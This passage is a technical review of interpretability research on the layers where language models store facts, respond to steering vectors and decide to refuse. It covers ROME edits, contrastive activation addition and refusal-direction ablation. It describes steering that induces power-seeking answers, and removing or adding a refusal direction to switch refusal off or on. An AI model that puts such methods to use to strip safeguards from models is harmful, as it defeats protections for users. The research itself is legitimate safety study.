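Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides the stored fact. The residual stream gathers information about the subject over many layers, and a strong enough write at one layer can outweigh what five or ten earlier or later layers add. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had conjectured in the ROME paper that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues find this surprising, since rearranging layers at random ruins a model. But Lad and colleagues showed that models tolerate swaps between neighbouring middle layers, which makes the idea more plausible for the middle of the network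 than for its ends.

They also suggest that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where the states carry a fact during an ordinary run, while editing finds where a change to the weights can alter the output, even if that layer never held the fact.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, work out a mechanism by which this can happen. Suppose that an MLP block's hidden activations differ between an Eiffel Tower prompt and a Colosseum prompt along a direction d, but that the output matrix maps d to zero, so the difference never leaves the block. Suppose also that a second direction e could change the answer but is equally active in both prompts. Neither matters in normal operation. Now patch along their combination, v = (d + e)/√2, from prompt A into prompt B. The patch adds

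(v·a_A − v·a_B) v

where a_A and a_B are the activations. The difference in brackets comes entirely from d, but half of the push goes along e, and the answer changes. The patch has opened a pathway that the model was not using.

In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the answer in this way. The effect vanished when they removed the part of each direction that the output matrix maps to zero. Copying the block's whole activation from the other prompt also did almost nothing, which is hard to explain if the block was supplying the fact. They then showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 are close to an intervention along a single direction of the same kind. When they removed the zero-mapped part, that intervention's rewrite score fell below 0.001. A rank-one edit can therefore succeed in a block that plays no part in recalling the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't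 count this against ROME, whose purpose is to change the model, but against inferring from its success that the edited block stored the fact. The close match begins just above layer 18, where ROME generalised best, so it explains edits in the "wrong" layers better than edits in the recommended one. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds to the wider argument that such directions are illusory.

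An intervention's strength seems to matter as much as its location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (parallel units within attention blocks) in Alpaca-7B as the likely location of truthfulness. When they added a simple difference of averages to the heads' outputs, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. When they instead optimised the edit for truthful answers, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as fine-tuning all the attention output matrices. Editing a single randomly chosen head was enough in 5 of 24 draws, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. A weak edit may succeed only where the model already uses the information, while an optimised edit may succeed in many more places, and ROME also optimises the value it writes.

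### Where an edit survives rephrasing and retraining

Depth may still affect how thorough an edit is, even if editing almost any layer can change the answer to one prompt. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue this against Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sports, and varied only which components the training could change. In one condition, they selected components by causal tracing. In another, they selected the MLP blocks where probes for an athlete's sport rapidly become accurate, which they regard as the blocks that look up the fact. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

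On the prompts used in training, every choice of where to edit did about equally well. When the question came as multiple choice, edits to the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits placed by other methods. Guo and colleagues then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly overwritten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the tracing-guided edits, probes could still read the old sport from early layers almost perfectly. This suggests that the facts came back because those edits had mostly changed how later layers extract the sport.

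These results qualify Hase and colleagues' conclusion but don't contradict it, because causal tracing does badly in both studies. The multiple-choice result supports localisation more strongly than the retraining result does. The retraining gap between 20% and 63% is weaker evidence than it looks, because training all components, or a random selection of them, came fairly close to training the lookup layers. For CounterFact facts, retraining recovered at most 7% whichever components the edit had changed, so the test could not distinguish the methods.

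Later studies agree that the layer matters, but not on how to choose it. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at every layer and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer came close. For GPT-2 XL, it scored 99.9% on a standard question set, against 100% for the best layer per fact, and 83% against 89% on its hardest one. The layer chosen by causal tracing scored 69% on that hardest set. The best layers were largely the same across datasets, but their position in the network varied between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that default layers don't carry over reliably between its four models.

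*HiEdit* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It selects layers separately for each fact in Llama-3-8B and does better than random selection, tending to select layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases. This difference between topics comes from 32 facts, and random selection is a weaker baseline than the best fixed layer.

The choice of layer can also affect how far an edit generalises more than it affects success on the edited prompt. In GPT-2 XL, Datta and colleagues' choice of layer beat random layers by 13 points on the edited prompt and by 22 on paraphrases. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares the last three layers of Gemma3 with layers picked by tracing or for each input. Success on the edited item stayed between 94.8% and 96.0%, while a stricter test of generalisation rose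 from 70.9% for the last three layers to 75.0% and 76.3% for the other two choices. *LSTMem* (2026) writes the same facts into different bands of layers in Qwen3.5-2B, with the number of trainable weights held constant, and finds that depth still strongly affects how the edit behaves. The differences between depths are therefore unlikely to come only from how many weights an edit may change.

### Questions that need more than one step

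An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions, tests this. In an example from *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), a model that learns that Keir Starmer is the British prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. The depth of the edit could matter here. If the edit instead changed whom Starmer married, a question about the prime minister's spouse would not contain his name. The model would have to work out the name internally, perhaps above the edited layer and at a different token, so a ROME edit keyed to the name's last token might never take effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the two cases separately in GPT-J, with 240 questions that use the edited fact first and 359 that use it second.

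Although reasoning models write out the intermediate name, which ought to help, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that weight edits work less well on them than on general-purpose models. An edited model can produce the right next token and then return to the outdated fact as it reasons. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) shows this in Qwen3. After training on the false fact that Japan's official language is Swedish, the model recalled it, then wrote that in reality the language is Japanese and answered accordingly. In another case it labelled the new fact "fictional". According to *CRANE* (2026), which studies reasoning models that also take images, the usual scores miss such failures because they leave out the reasoning.

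Such reversals fit the idea that an edit overrides a fact without removing the other ways the model can retrieve it. A long chain of reasoning mentions the fact repeatedly in different wording, and each mention is another opportunity for the model to retrieve the original version. The Japanese example could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the new fact conflicts with almost everything else the model has learned about Japan.

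### Why editing depths look early

Most of the layers recommended for editing lie in the first 40% of the network, well before patches at the last position begin to work. Much of this gap is explained by where the edit is made. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens, over a few neighbouring layers at a time, in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking this attention in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Before that point, information related to the subject had built up at its last token, mainly through early MLP blocks. For "Iron Man", the logit lens showed "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor" among the leading candidates at layer 40. An edit at the subject token contributes to this information before it reaches the last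 position, which matches the order in the calendar sums, where influence passes from the input word to the last position.

| Model (layers) | Source | What the depth refers to | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Meng and colleagues (ROME) | largest tracing effect at the subject | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 XL (48) | Meng and colleagues (ROME) | edits generalise best | 0.38 |
| GPT-J (28) | Meng and colleagues (MEMIT) | layers that MEMIT edits | 0.11–0.29 |
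| Llama-3-8B (32) | Guo and colleagues | edits hold up best under multiple choice | 0.06–0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | *HiEdit* | layers favoured for two topics | 0.44–0.75 |
| GPT-J (28) | Hase and colleagues | ROME changes the answer | 0.04–0.89 |

The two Llama-3-8B rows are very different, although the network is the same. Guo and colleagues looked for the source of a fact, while *HiEdit* looked for layers where its own kind of update works well.

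Of the ranges in the table, only Hase and colleagues' shows where editing stops working, and it extends almost to the last layer. ROME still changed GPT-J's answer at layer 25 of 28, whereas Zahedi and colleagues found that swapping the state at a country's name in Gemma-3-4B had no effect from a depth of 0.65 onward. Both interventions act on the subject and depend on later attention to pass the change on. The results most likely differ because a swap inserts a state the model computed for another country, while ROME optimises a vector to produce the new answer through the few attention blocks that remain. If so, by the definition of commitment used here, a model can be committed against an ordinary swap at two thirds of its depth and still change its answer under an optimised edit at nine tenths. However, the two results come from different models, and ROME's edited weights also apply at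 every other token, which might help it in the last layers. Swapping subject states at each layer of GPT-J, on the same 652 facts, would show how much of the difference comes from the optimisation.

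## Steering: where an added direction changes behaviour

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights, whereas ROME optimises a vector and writes it into a layer's weights. The steering vector is usually a plain, unoptimised average, and it is often meant to change a tendency that runs through a whole reply, such as cheerfulness or a desire for power. In most sweeps over layers, the effect is strongest between about a third and three quarters of the way through the network. However, pushing a model toward a particular answer word seems to work only in the last fifth, and the same layer of the same architecture can be among the best for one purpose and useless for the other.

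### Making and adding a steering vector

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, describe how it works. The experimenter takes a multiple-choice question and appends either the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour or the letter of the opposite answer. The two prompts differ only in that letter. The experimenter saves the state at the letter after layer L in both runs, and averages the difference over hundreds of questions:

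v = mean of [h_L(question, target answer) − h_L(question, opposite answer)]

When the model later writes a reply, the experimenter adds αv to h_L at every token position. α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction.

An averaged steering vector can fail to capture the behaviour it is meant to produce. Cao and colleagues give an example in which a user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secret. They appended the letter for keeping it, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama-2-7B continue. The model advised against keeping the gold. Its activations at the letter evidently didn't represent what it was about to write, and a vector built from such activations may fail at any layer.

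Cao and colleagues therefore train the vector so that adding it makes replies with the target behaviour more probable than the opposite ones, and subtracting it does the reverse. When asked whether it would like to become President of the United States, the unsteered model answered that it would not aspire to the role. With the trained power-seeking vector added at double strength, it answered that it definitely would.

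A depth sweep repeats the procedure at one layer after another. The experimenter normally computes a new vector at each layer and adds it at that same layer, so the source layer (where the vector comes from) and the layer where it is applied change together. A weak result at layer 5 could therefore mean that later layers can't use a vector added there, or that the states at layer 5 yield a poor vector.

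The size of the push is another complication. States tend to grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a large disturbance early on and a small one later. Wang and colleagues correct for this in their emotion experiments by scaling the vector to the current state:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

Here v has length 1 and α is usually 0.12, so the push is usually 12% of the state's length at every layer. They also remove v's components along the two directions in which their samples vary most, since that variation may have little to do with emotion.

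### Why both ends of the network are difficult

The effect of a small push on the output is approximately

change in logits ≈ α J_L(x) v

where J_L(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the state after layer L. It combines everything the remaining layers do to a small change on input x. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, use this matrix to explain why steering vectors move some inputs the wrong way.

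The Jacobian from an early layer to the output combines many nonlinear steps whose effect depends on the prompt, so adding the same vector there can push different prompts toward different outputs. After the last layers, the Jacobian is little more than the output matrix. Adding a vector there has a more predictable effect, but it can only make particular words more or less likely, because the model has almost no computation left to work out, for example, what a cheerful answer to a given question would contain.

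Okamoto and Sarti's early additions to Llama-3.3-70B, which barely reached the last layer, fit the first half of this account. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives more direct evidence on what happens to early additions. Billa added small random vectors to the states of Gemma-2-2B and measured how far the logits moved per unit added. On arithmetic prompts, the figure was 1,038 at layer 18 and 415 at layer 24. Steering worked better at layers where this sensitivity was lower, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 for five kinds of prompt. Evidently, later computation amplifies an early addition, but not toward the intended word. Some of the decline must reflect longer states, in which one unit is a smaller share of the whole. The figure also jumps to 1,469 at the last layer.

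In Llama-3.1-8B, whether early or late layers respond more erratically to steering depends on the concept. Azizi and colleagues measured how unevenly the model's loss responds to pushes in different directions. This unevenness fell with depth for refusal, from 1,990 at layer 10 to 462 at layer 20, but rose for positive sentiment, from 94 at layer 8 to 1,279 at layer 24.

Wang and colleagues turn the two limits into a formula:

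steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The first factor requires that the states encode the emotion well enough, and the second that enough layers remain to act on the added direction. For each model, θ and τ were chosen to best predict the steering peak. The prediction was exactly right for Qwen2.5-Omni, at layer 20, but off by one layer for Phi-4-Multimodal and by nine for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

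A formula with two adjustable numbers for each model can easily match a single peak, so its successes are weaker evidence than its failure. The fitted minimum number of remaining layers, τ, is 0 for Qwen and 14 for Phi-4, which is an odd difference between networks of similar depth if steering really needs such a minimum. The formula is a reasonable description of the two limits, but these fits are weak evidence for it.

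### Sweeps of whole-reply behaviour

Cao and colleagues report that layer 15 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers (relative depth 0.47) was chosen in the original sweep of contrastive activation addition. Their own trained vectors also worked best at that layer, although vectors trained at other layers gave some control. For Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, they chose layer 13 (relative depth 0.41) after trying contrastive activation addition on 50 held-out questions. They tried only middle layers of Mistral, so they could not have found a peak near either end.

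He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, tested every layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers, for how well steering there made the model refuse harmful requests. One method was contrastive activation addition. The other strengthened or switched off relevant features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Both methods worked best at about layers 8 to 13, or 0.31 to 0.50 of the depth, and less well at earlier and later layers. The unsteered model already refused nearly all of the test requests, which left little room for one layer to do better than another.

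Azizi and colleagues report the best layer for four behaviours in each of three models. The table converts their layers to relative depths.

| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Mistral-7B (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Correcting misconceptions | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Respectful answers to provocation | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

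The refusal row corresponds to layers 20, 10 and 8. This spread doesn't rule out a common depth, because Azizi and colleagues tested only three layers for each entry. For refusal these were layers 10, 16 and 20 in Qwen and Llama, and 8, 10 and 12 in Mistral. The best layer was at the edge of the tested range in all three models, so each true peak may lie outside that range. The tests would have missed a late peak in Mistral because they stopped at layer 12.

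They also steered with only the part of the vector along the 15 directions to which the model's loss is least sensitive, and scored the first generated token. Even at Qwen's least bad layer, this made refusal less likely on 71% of inputs. I would not infer a difference between model families from these numbers.

### Testing the 26-fold gap

Wang and colleagues found that the best layer for reading an emotion isn't the best one for steering it. They reported a difference in steering effect of about 26-fold for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni. Three of the conditions they tested are enough to check this figure.

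| Layers steered | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 (best for the probe) | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The factor of 26 comes from dividing the first row by the last, which compares steering four layers with steering one. When only one layer is steered in each case, the ratio is about 7, and the interval for layer 18 includes zero. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than the number of layers, since a factor of 7 is most of a factor of 26. In absolute terms, the number of layers matters more. Moving the steering from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to the joy score, and steering three more layers adds another 0.40.

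A ratio with a denominator this close to zero is also unstable. Subtracting the effect of a random direction from each row leaves 0.002 at layer 27 and raises the two ratios to more than 300 and more than 100. Those ratios are unreliable, and the original 26 has the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence in their full sweep of 16,800 replies, in which they steered each of the 28 layers separately for three emotions at two strengths. The effect on joy reached +0.194 at layer 18 and was close to zero in the first six layers and the last three. They also steered twelve pairs of layers, and the strongest pairs combined layers 14, 18 and 22. Every pair contains two layers, so the number of layers steered can't explain why some pairs had a stronger effect. The position of the steered layers therefore matters, though nobody has shown that it makes a 26-fold difference.

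The sweep is less convincing for the other emotions. The peaks were +0.079 for anger and +0.040 for sadness, and sadness had a second peak at layer 5 at the lower strength. When GPT-5.5 replaced the original classifier in scoring replies from the four-layer condition, joy still rose by 0.246, but anger and sadness rose by only about 0.02. The claim about depth in Qwen therefore depends mostly on the results for joy.

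Wang and colleagues train the probe on states from sound or images and test it on text. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy on text is highest at layer 27, but it reaches 95% of that maximum by layer 20, which is also the best steering layer at the usual strength. The seven-layer gap between the best probing and steering layers comes from using the peak of an accuracy curve that is almost flat between those layers.

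They had set two criteria in advance, either of which would count as a separation between reading and steering. The first required the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers to be below 0.30. It was between 0.36 and 0.55 in the three models, so none met this criterion. The second required the two peaks to be at least five layers apart, and all three models met it. Layers with better probes tend to be somewhat better for steering, but good probe accuracy isn't enough, as layer 27 shows.

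### Answer words that respond only near the end

Billa steered facts instead of moods, and found no effect in the middle of the network. In one experiment, Billa took 20 prompts whose answer is Paris and 20 whose answer is London, subtracted the average state for London from the average state for Paris, and added the difference to the model's state on the London prompts. Adding it at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13 did not change the continuation. In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering worked at layer 13 but had no effect at layer 8.

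The same happened in Gemma with arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as plurals, and analogies. Steering worked best at layers 22 to 24. At layer 13, the probability of the target word rose by 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other four. The sizes of the late effects are less certain, because Billa's tables give both 0.350 and 0.157 for sequences at layer 24.

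Billa explains the late effect through the output matrix. If C stands for the final normalisation followed by that matrix, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so adding the direction d favours the target word if C(d) gives that word a high score. The logit lens applies the same C to the state, and its accuracy therefore indicates whether the answers at a layer already line up with the output words. In Gemma, its accuracy was zero through layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt and passed 10% somewhere between layers 17 and 22.

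To test this more widely, Billa built concept families, which are sets of prompts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and solid or liquid. Across 24 of these families, the correlation between a family's best lens accuracy and its best steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in the five models tested. Part of this correlation comes from families in which both are near zero. Among families with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

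One exception, odd and even numbers, supports the explanation. The lens was fairly accurate for them, yet steering hardly worked, and when Billa applied C to the steering direction itself, the target word ranked below 13,000th. Ordinary linear probes didn't help find the right layer, because they told target prompts from other prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, including those where steering had no effect. Reading and steering disagree here too, but this time the probe succeeds at earlier layers than steering does, rather than later ones.

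The approximation leaves out all the layers between the added direction and the output. That omits little when the direction is added at layer 24, but half the network when it is added at layer 13. A direction added at layer 13 doesn't have to line up with the output word if later layers convert it into that word, which is how swapping a country's name in the middle layers changes the capital the model gives. Billa's account therefore explains the success of late steering better than the failure of steering in the middle layers.

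The failure could have at least two other causes. The last position may not hold the answer yet. In *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, even swapping the state barely changed Gemma-2-2B's behaviour before 62% of its depth, about layer 16. The added vector may also be too small. Billa adds the difference between the averages without scaling it as Wang and colleagues do. That difference is small at a layer where Paris and London prompts still produce similar states at the last position.

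Billa thinks the middle layers contain the answer in a form that a simple direction can't reach. The evidence comes from a small neural network trained to correct each state before the output matrix is applied. Billa writes that the network's accuracy exceeds 70% at layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt, but in Billa's tables it doesn't pass 50% until layer 19 for word changes and layer 20 for analogies, and it never reaches 70% for either. The claim holds up better for the other three kinds, though the trained network may be computing part of the answer itself.

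### One answer word or a whole reply

In Gemma-2-2B, He and colleagues found that steering refusal worked best at layers 8 to 13, while Billa found that steering at layer 13 had no effect on factual answers. One study used the instruction-tuned version and the other the base version, which could account for some of the difference. The two kinds of steering also require later layers to do different things.

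Adding a joy or refusal vector changes the kind of reply the model gives, but later layers still have to produce words that fit both that kind of reply and the question. A "Paris" vector added near the output already makes the intended word more likely, and further processing can only disrupt that effect.

In whole-reply steering, the effect of a vector too weak to change the first word can still build up over a paragraph. The experimenter adds the vector again at each new token, and each word the model picks becomes part of the input for the next. In the layers above the one where the vector is added, attention at later positions also uses the altered states.

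Azizi and colleagues removed the part of a steering vector to which the output is most sensitive. That part made up only 1 to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing it hardly changed the first token but improved whole replies in all 25 conditions they tested. With the full vector, the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's steered and unsteered predictions roughly doubled over the course of a reply.

The scoring differs too. Wang and colleagues' classifier credits any joyful wording in up to 80 tokens, while Billa measures only the probability of one word.

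Billa's explanation doesn't carry over to emotions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the effect of steering was already fading by the layers where the emotion word was among the lens's top candidates, although alignment with the output should make steering work best there. Not every behaviour stops responding to steering in late layers. Billa also steered refusal in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and this worked from layer 8 through layer 15, the last.

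Function vectors help separate the effect of output length from the effect of what a vector encodes. A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The experimenter shows the model prompts with ten worked examples, averages the output of each selected attention head across them, and adds the sum of these averages to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. The answer is a single word, as in Billa's experiments, but the original work reports that these vectors take effect in early and middle layers. This would make sense if the vector supplies the task and the remaining layers still have to find the answer. In that case, the depth at which a vector works depends more on what it encodes than on how many tokens the experimenter scores.

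### How much the best layer varies between models

Function vectors have also had the broadest test across models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included opposites, past tenses, capitals and translation. They added the vector at each layer in turn and compared the best result with the model's accuracy when given five examples in the prompt.

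With the usual settings, the best layer recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. The range of good layers varied widely by model and task, and some models did not respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues also tested task vectors, which replace the state instead of adding to it and so are closer to patching. These reached the 90% mark in 35% of combinations. Their accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average, so it depends heavily on choosing the right layer.

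Some of the failures had little to do with depth. When Da Silva and colleagues also varied the strength of the function vector and the number of attention heads used to build it, the share above 90% rose from 20% to 52%. On the capitals task in Mistral-7B, the vector had no effect until they built it from 128 heads, so a sweep over layers with the default handful of heads would have found no layer that works. The vector kept improving up to 512 heads.

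These results add to the doubts about calling Wang and colleagues' steering zone, which was found in three models, an architectural invariant. They don't refute the zone directly, because a vector for translation may behave differently from a vector for joy.

Evidence from frontier models is limited. Billa cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect its behaviour. The representations were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers, which agrees with the peaks in Qwen2.5-Omni. However, where emotions are represented can be a poor guide to where steering works best.

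Commitment as defined here depends on where steering stops working, but most of these studies report only where it works best. The table gives both depths when the results allow it, each as layer number divided by number of layers.

| Model (layers) | Source | Target of the push | Result by relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32) | Cao and colleagues | behavioural traits | best at 0.47 |
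| Mistral-7B (32) | Cao and colleagues | behavioural traits | best at 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it (26) | He and colleagues | refusal | best at 0.31–0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | Wang and colleagues | three emotions | best at 0.61–0.71, almost nothing from 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16) | Billa | refusal | works at 0.50–0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B (26) | Billa | one answer word | best at 0.85–0.92, almost nothing at 0.50 |
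| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct (16) | Billa | the word "Paris" | works at 0.81, nothing at 0.50 |

Only the Qwen2.5-Omni row shows a depth after which steering fails. That depth is 0.89, well past the 0.65 at which swapping a country's state stops working in Gemma-3-4B. The two studies use different models and tasks, and they also intervene at different positions. A swap at the country's name fails once attention has copied its information to later tokens. Wang and colleagues steer every token the model generates, including the one whose state goes to the output matrix. Their steering doesn't depend on attention to carry the change forward, so it can still work at depths where changing the input word no longer does.

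## Ablation: what removing a direction or a component says about depth

Ablation is a poor guide to the depth at which a model commits to an answer. It tests what the model relies on by removing a direction, an attention head or a whole layer. The best-known result on refusal comes from removing a direction at every layer at once, so it can't be used to tell which layer mattered. When experimenters remove a single head or layer instead, later layers often compensate for part of the damage.

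### Removing a direction everywhere, adding it once

Directional ablation removes the part of a state h that lies along a chosen direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is a vector of length 1, and r̂ · h measures how much of the state lies along it. The operation is steering with a strength of −(r̂ · h), so the strength depends on the state. If no layer has yet written anything along r̂, there is nothing to remove, even at a depth where adding r̂ would have a strong effect. After the component along r̂ is removed at one layer, a later layer can also write along r̂ again.

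Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed the refusal direction at every layer and token position to keep it from coming back. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and 18 to 80 layers. Each model's direction came from a single layer, whose relative depth ranged from 0.26 to 0.78 across models, with a median of 0.56.

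Removing the direction at every layer has the same result wherever the model uses it, so the success of the removal doesn't show at what depth models decide to refuse. The source layers and their median don't show this either. Arditi and colleagues left the last fifth of the network out of their search, because a direction from there might represent only the words that open a refusal. Three of the models have 80 layers, and their source layers lie at 0.26, 0.31 and 0.78 of the network's depth. The last of these is just below the cutoff, so a search without the limit might have chosen a later layer. The direction came from one of the last two tokens of the prompt in ten models, and from the fifth token from the end in the other three.

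Their other experiment is better evidence about depth. They added the direction only at its source layer, though at every token position, and the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Its source layer is halfway through the network, so the remaining layers were enough to turn the added vector into a refusal that fits the question.

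This shows that the outcome was still open at those depths, but not where it becomes fixed. The selection method also partly guaranteed success at the source layers, since Arditi and colleagues accepted only directions that induced refusal when added. Llama-3 70B barely met that condition. With the direction added at a depth of 0.31, the average log-odds that its first word would open a refusal were 0.13, close to even, compared with 6.9 for Gemma 7B. Billa's steering of refusal in a 16-layer Llama model, which worked through the last layer, is still more informative about how late the outcome can be changed.

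### Harmfulness is not refusal

The direction's meaning is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues point out that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at prompts where harmfulness and refusal did not coincide: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's state at the last token of the user's instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few tokens of chat formatting.

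At the end of the instruction, the model's states for harmful requests that it went on to answer were close to its states for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they were close to its states for harmless requests that it answered. So the states group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model will answer or refuse at the second.

Adding a direction taken from either position made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

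The unchanged "No" is the weaker part of this evidence. In a discussion under the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader asked what "refusal" meant in this test, and the researchers replied that they had counted "No" as a refusal word and that the direction may do little more than elicit such words. The model may have answered "No" because it still judged the request harmless, or because the direction pushed it toward that word. The switch to "Certainly" is harder to explain this way, because a general push toward refusal would work against it.

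Later work supports the separation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds only weak similarity between the two kinds of direction. *HARC* (2026) treats the gap between them as a weakness and trains models to couple them.

Because of this separation, the question of where the model decides to refuse has at least two answers. A judgement of harm at the end of the instruction affects the reply only if attention carries it to later positions, as with the month in a calendar sum. Two results from Llama-3.1-8B fit this order. Reblitz-Richardson's patches of harmful content had almost stopped working by layer 16. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens at the last position and found that the probability of a refusal's opening word rises gradually from about layer 11. These results would place the transfer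 between roughly a third and half of the way through the network. However, the two studies used different prompts and measures, and the lens shows only what can be read from the activations.

### More than one refusal direction

A single direction also appears too simple to describe refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) cites two earlier results. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that mediate refusal. Joad and colleagues extracted a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, and found that all eleven made models refuse about equally well but in different ways.

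Khindkar and Povarova compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. Gemma-2-9B refuses both. At layer 20, the directions that separate each kind of prompt from neutral prompts are about 75 degrees apart. The harmful-request direction has a cosine of 0.68 with a direction computed using Arditi and colleagues' method, compared with 0.24 for the self-reference direction. These angles are rough because, with ten prompts per category and 3,584 dimensions, many different directions would separate the prompts perfectly.

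If a refusal direction mixes several signals that arise at different depths, its source layer is a compromise between them and may not be where any of them forms. To study the signals separately, Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder to split the state into features, then switched off the 250 features most closely tied to one kind of prompt. They did this at layer 9, 20 or 31 of 42, one layer at a time, and had another model score how far the replies moved away from refusal. The table gives each effect as a share of the largest.

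| Features removed | Prompts tested | Depth 0.21 | Depth 0.48 | Depth 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful-request | harmful requests | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| harmful-request | questions about the model | not given | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| self-reference | questions about the model | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The top row is the clearest. Removing the harmful-request features did almost nothing at a depth of 0.21 but had effects of similar size at 0.48 and 0.74, where the confidence intervals exclude zero. The bottom row is much less certain. At layer 20 its interval includes zero, and each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, so a flat profile is hard to tell apart from no effect. As in steering sweeps, a weak result at layer 9 could also mean that the features found there capture the signal poorly.

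By layer 31, removing the harmful-request features affected both kinds of prompt. Where the model still declined, the wording changed from first-person refusals ("I cannot provide instructions") to third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. Khindkar and Povarova take this to mean that layer 31 produces the language of refusal rather than classifying the request. They also infer from the different profiles that the two kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms, rather than separate detectors that feed a shared mechanism. But a shared late stage would explain the effect on both kinds of prompt at least as easily, because removing part of it would affect both kinds of refusal.

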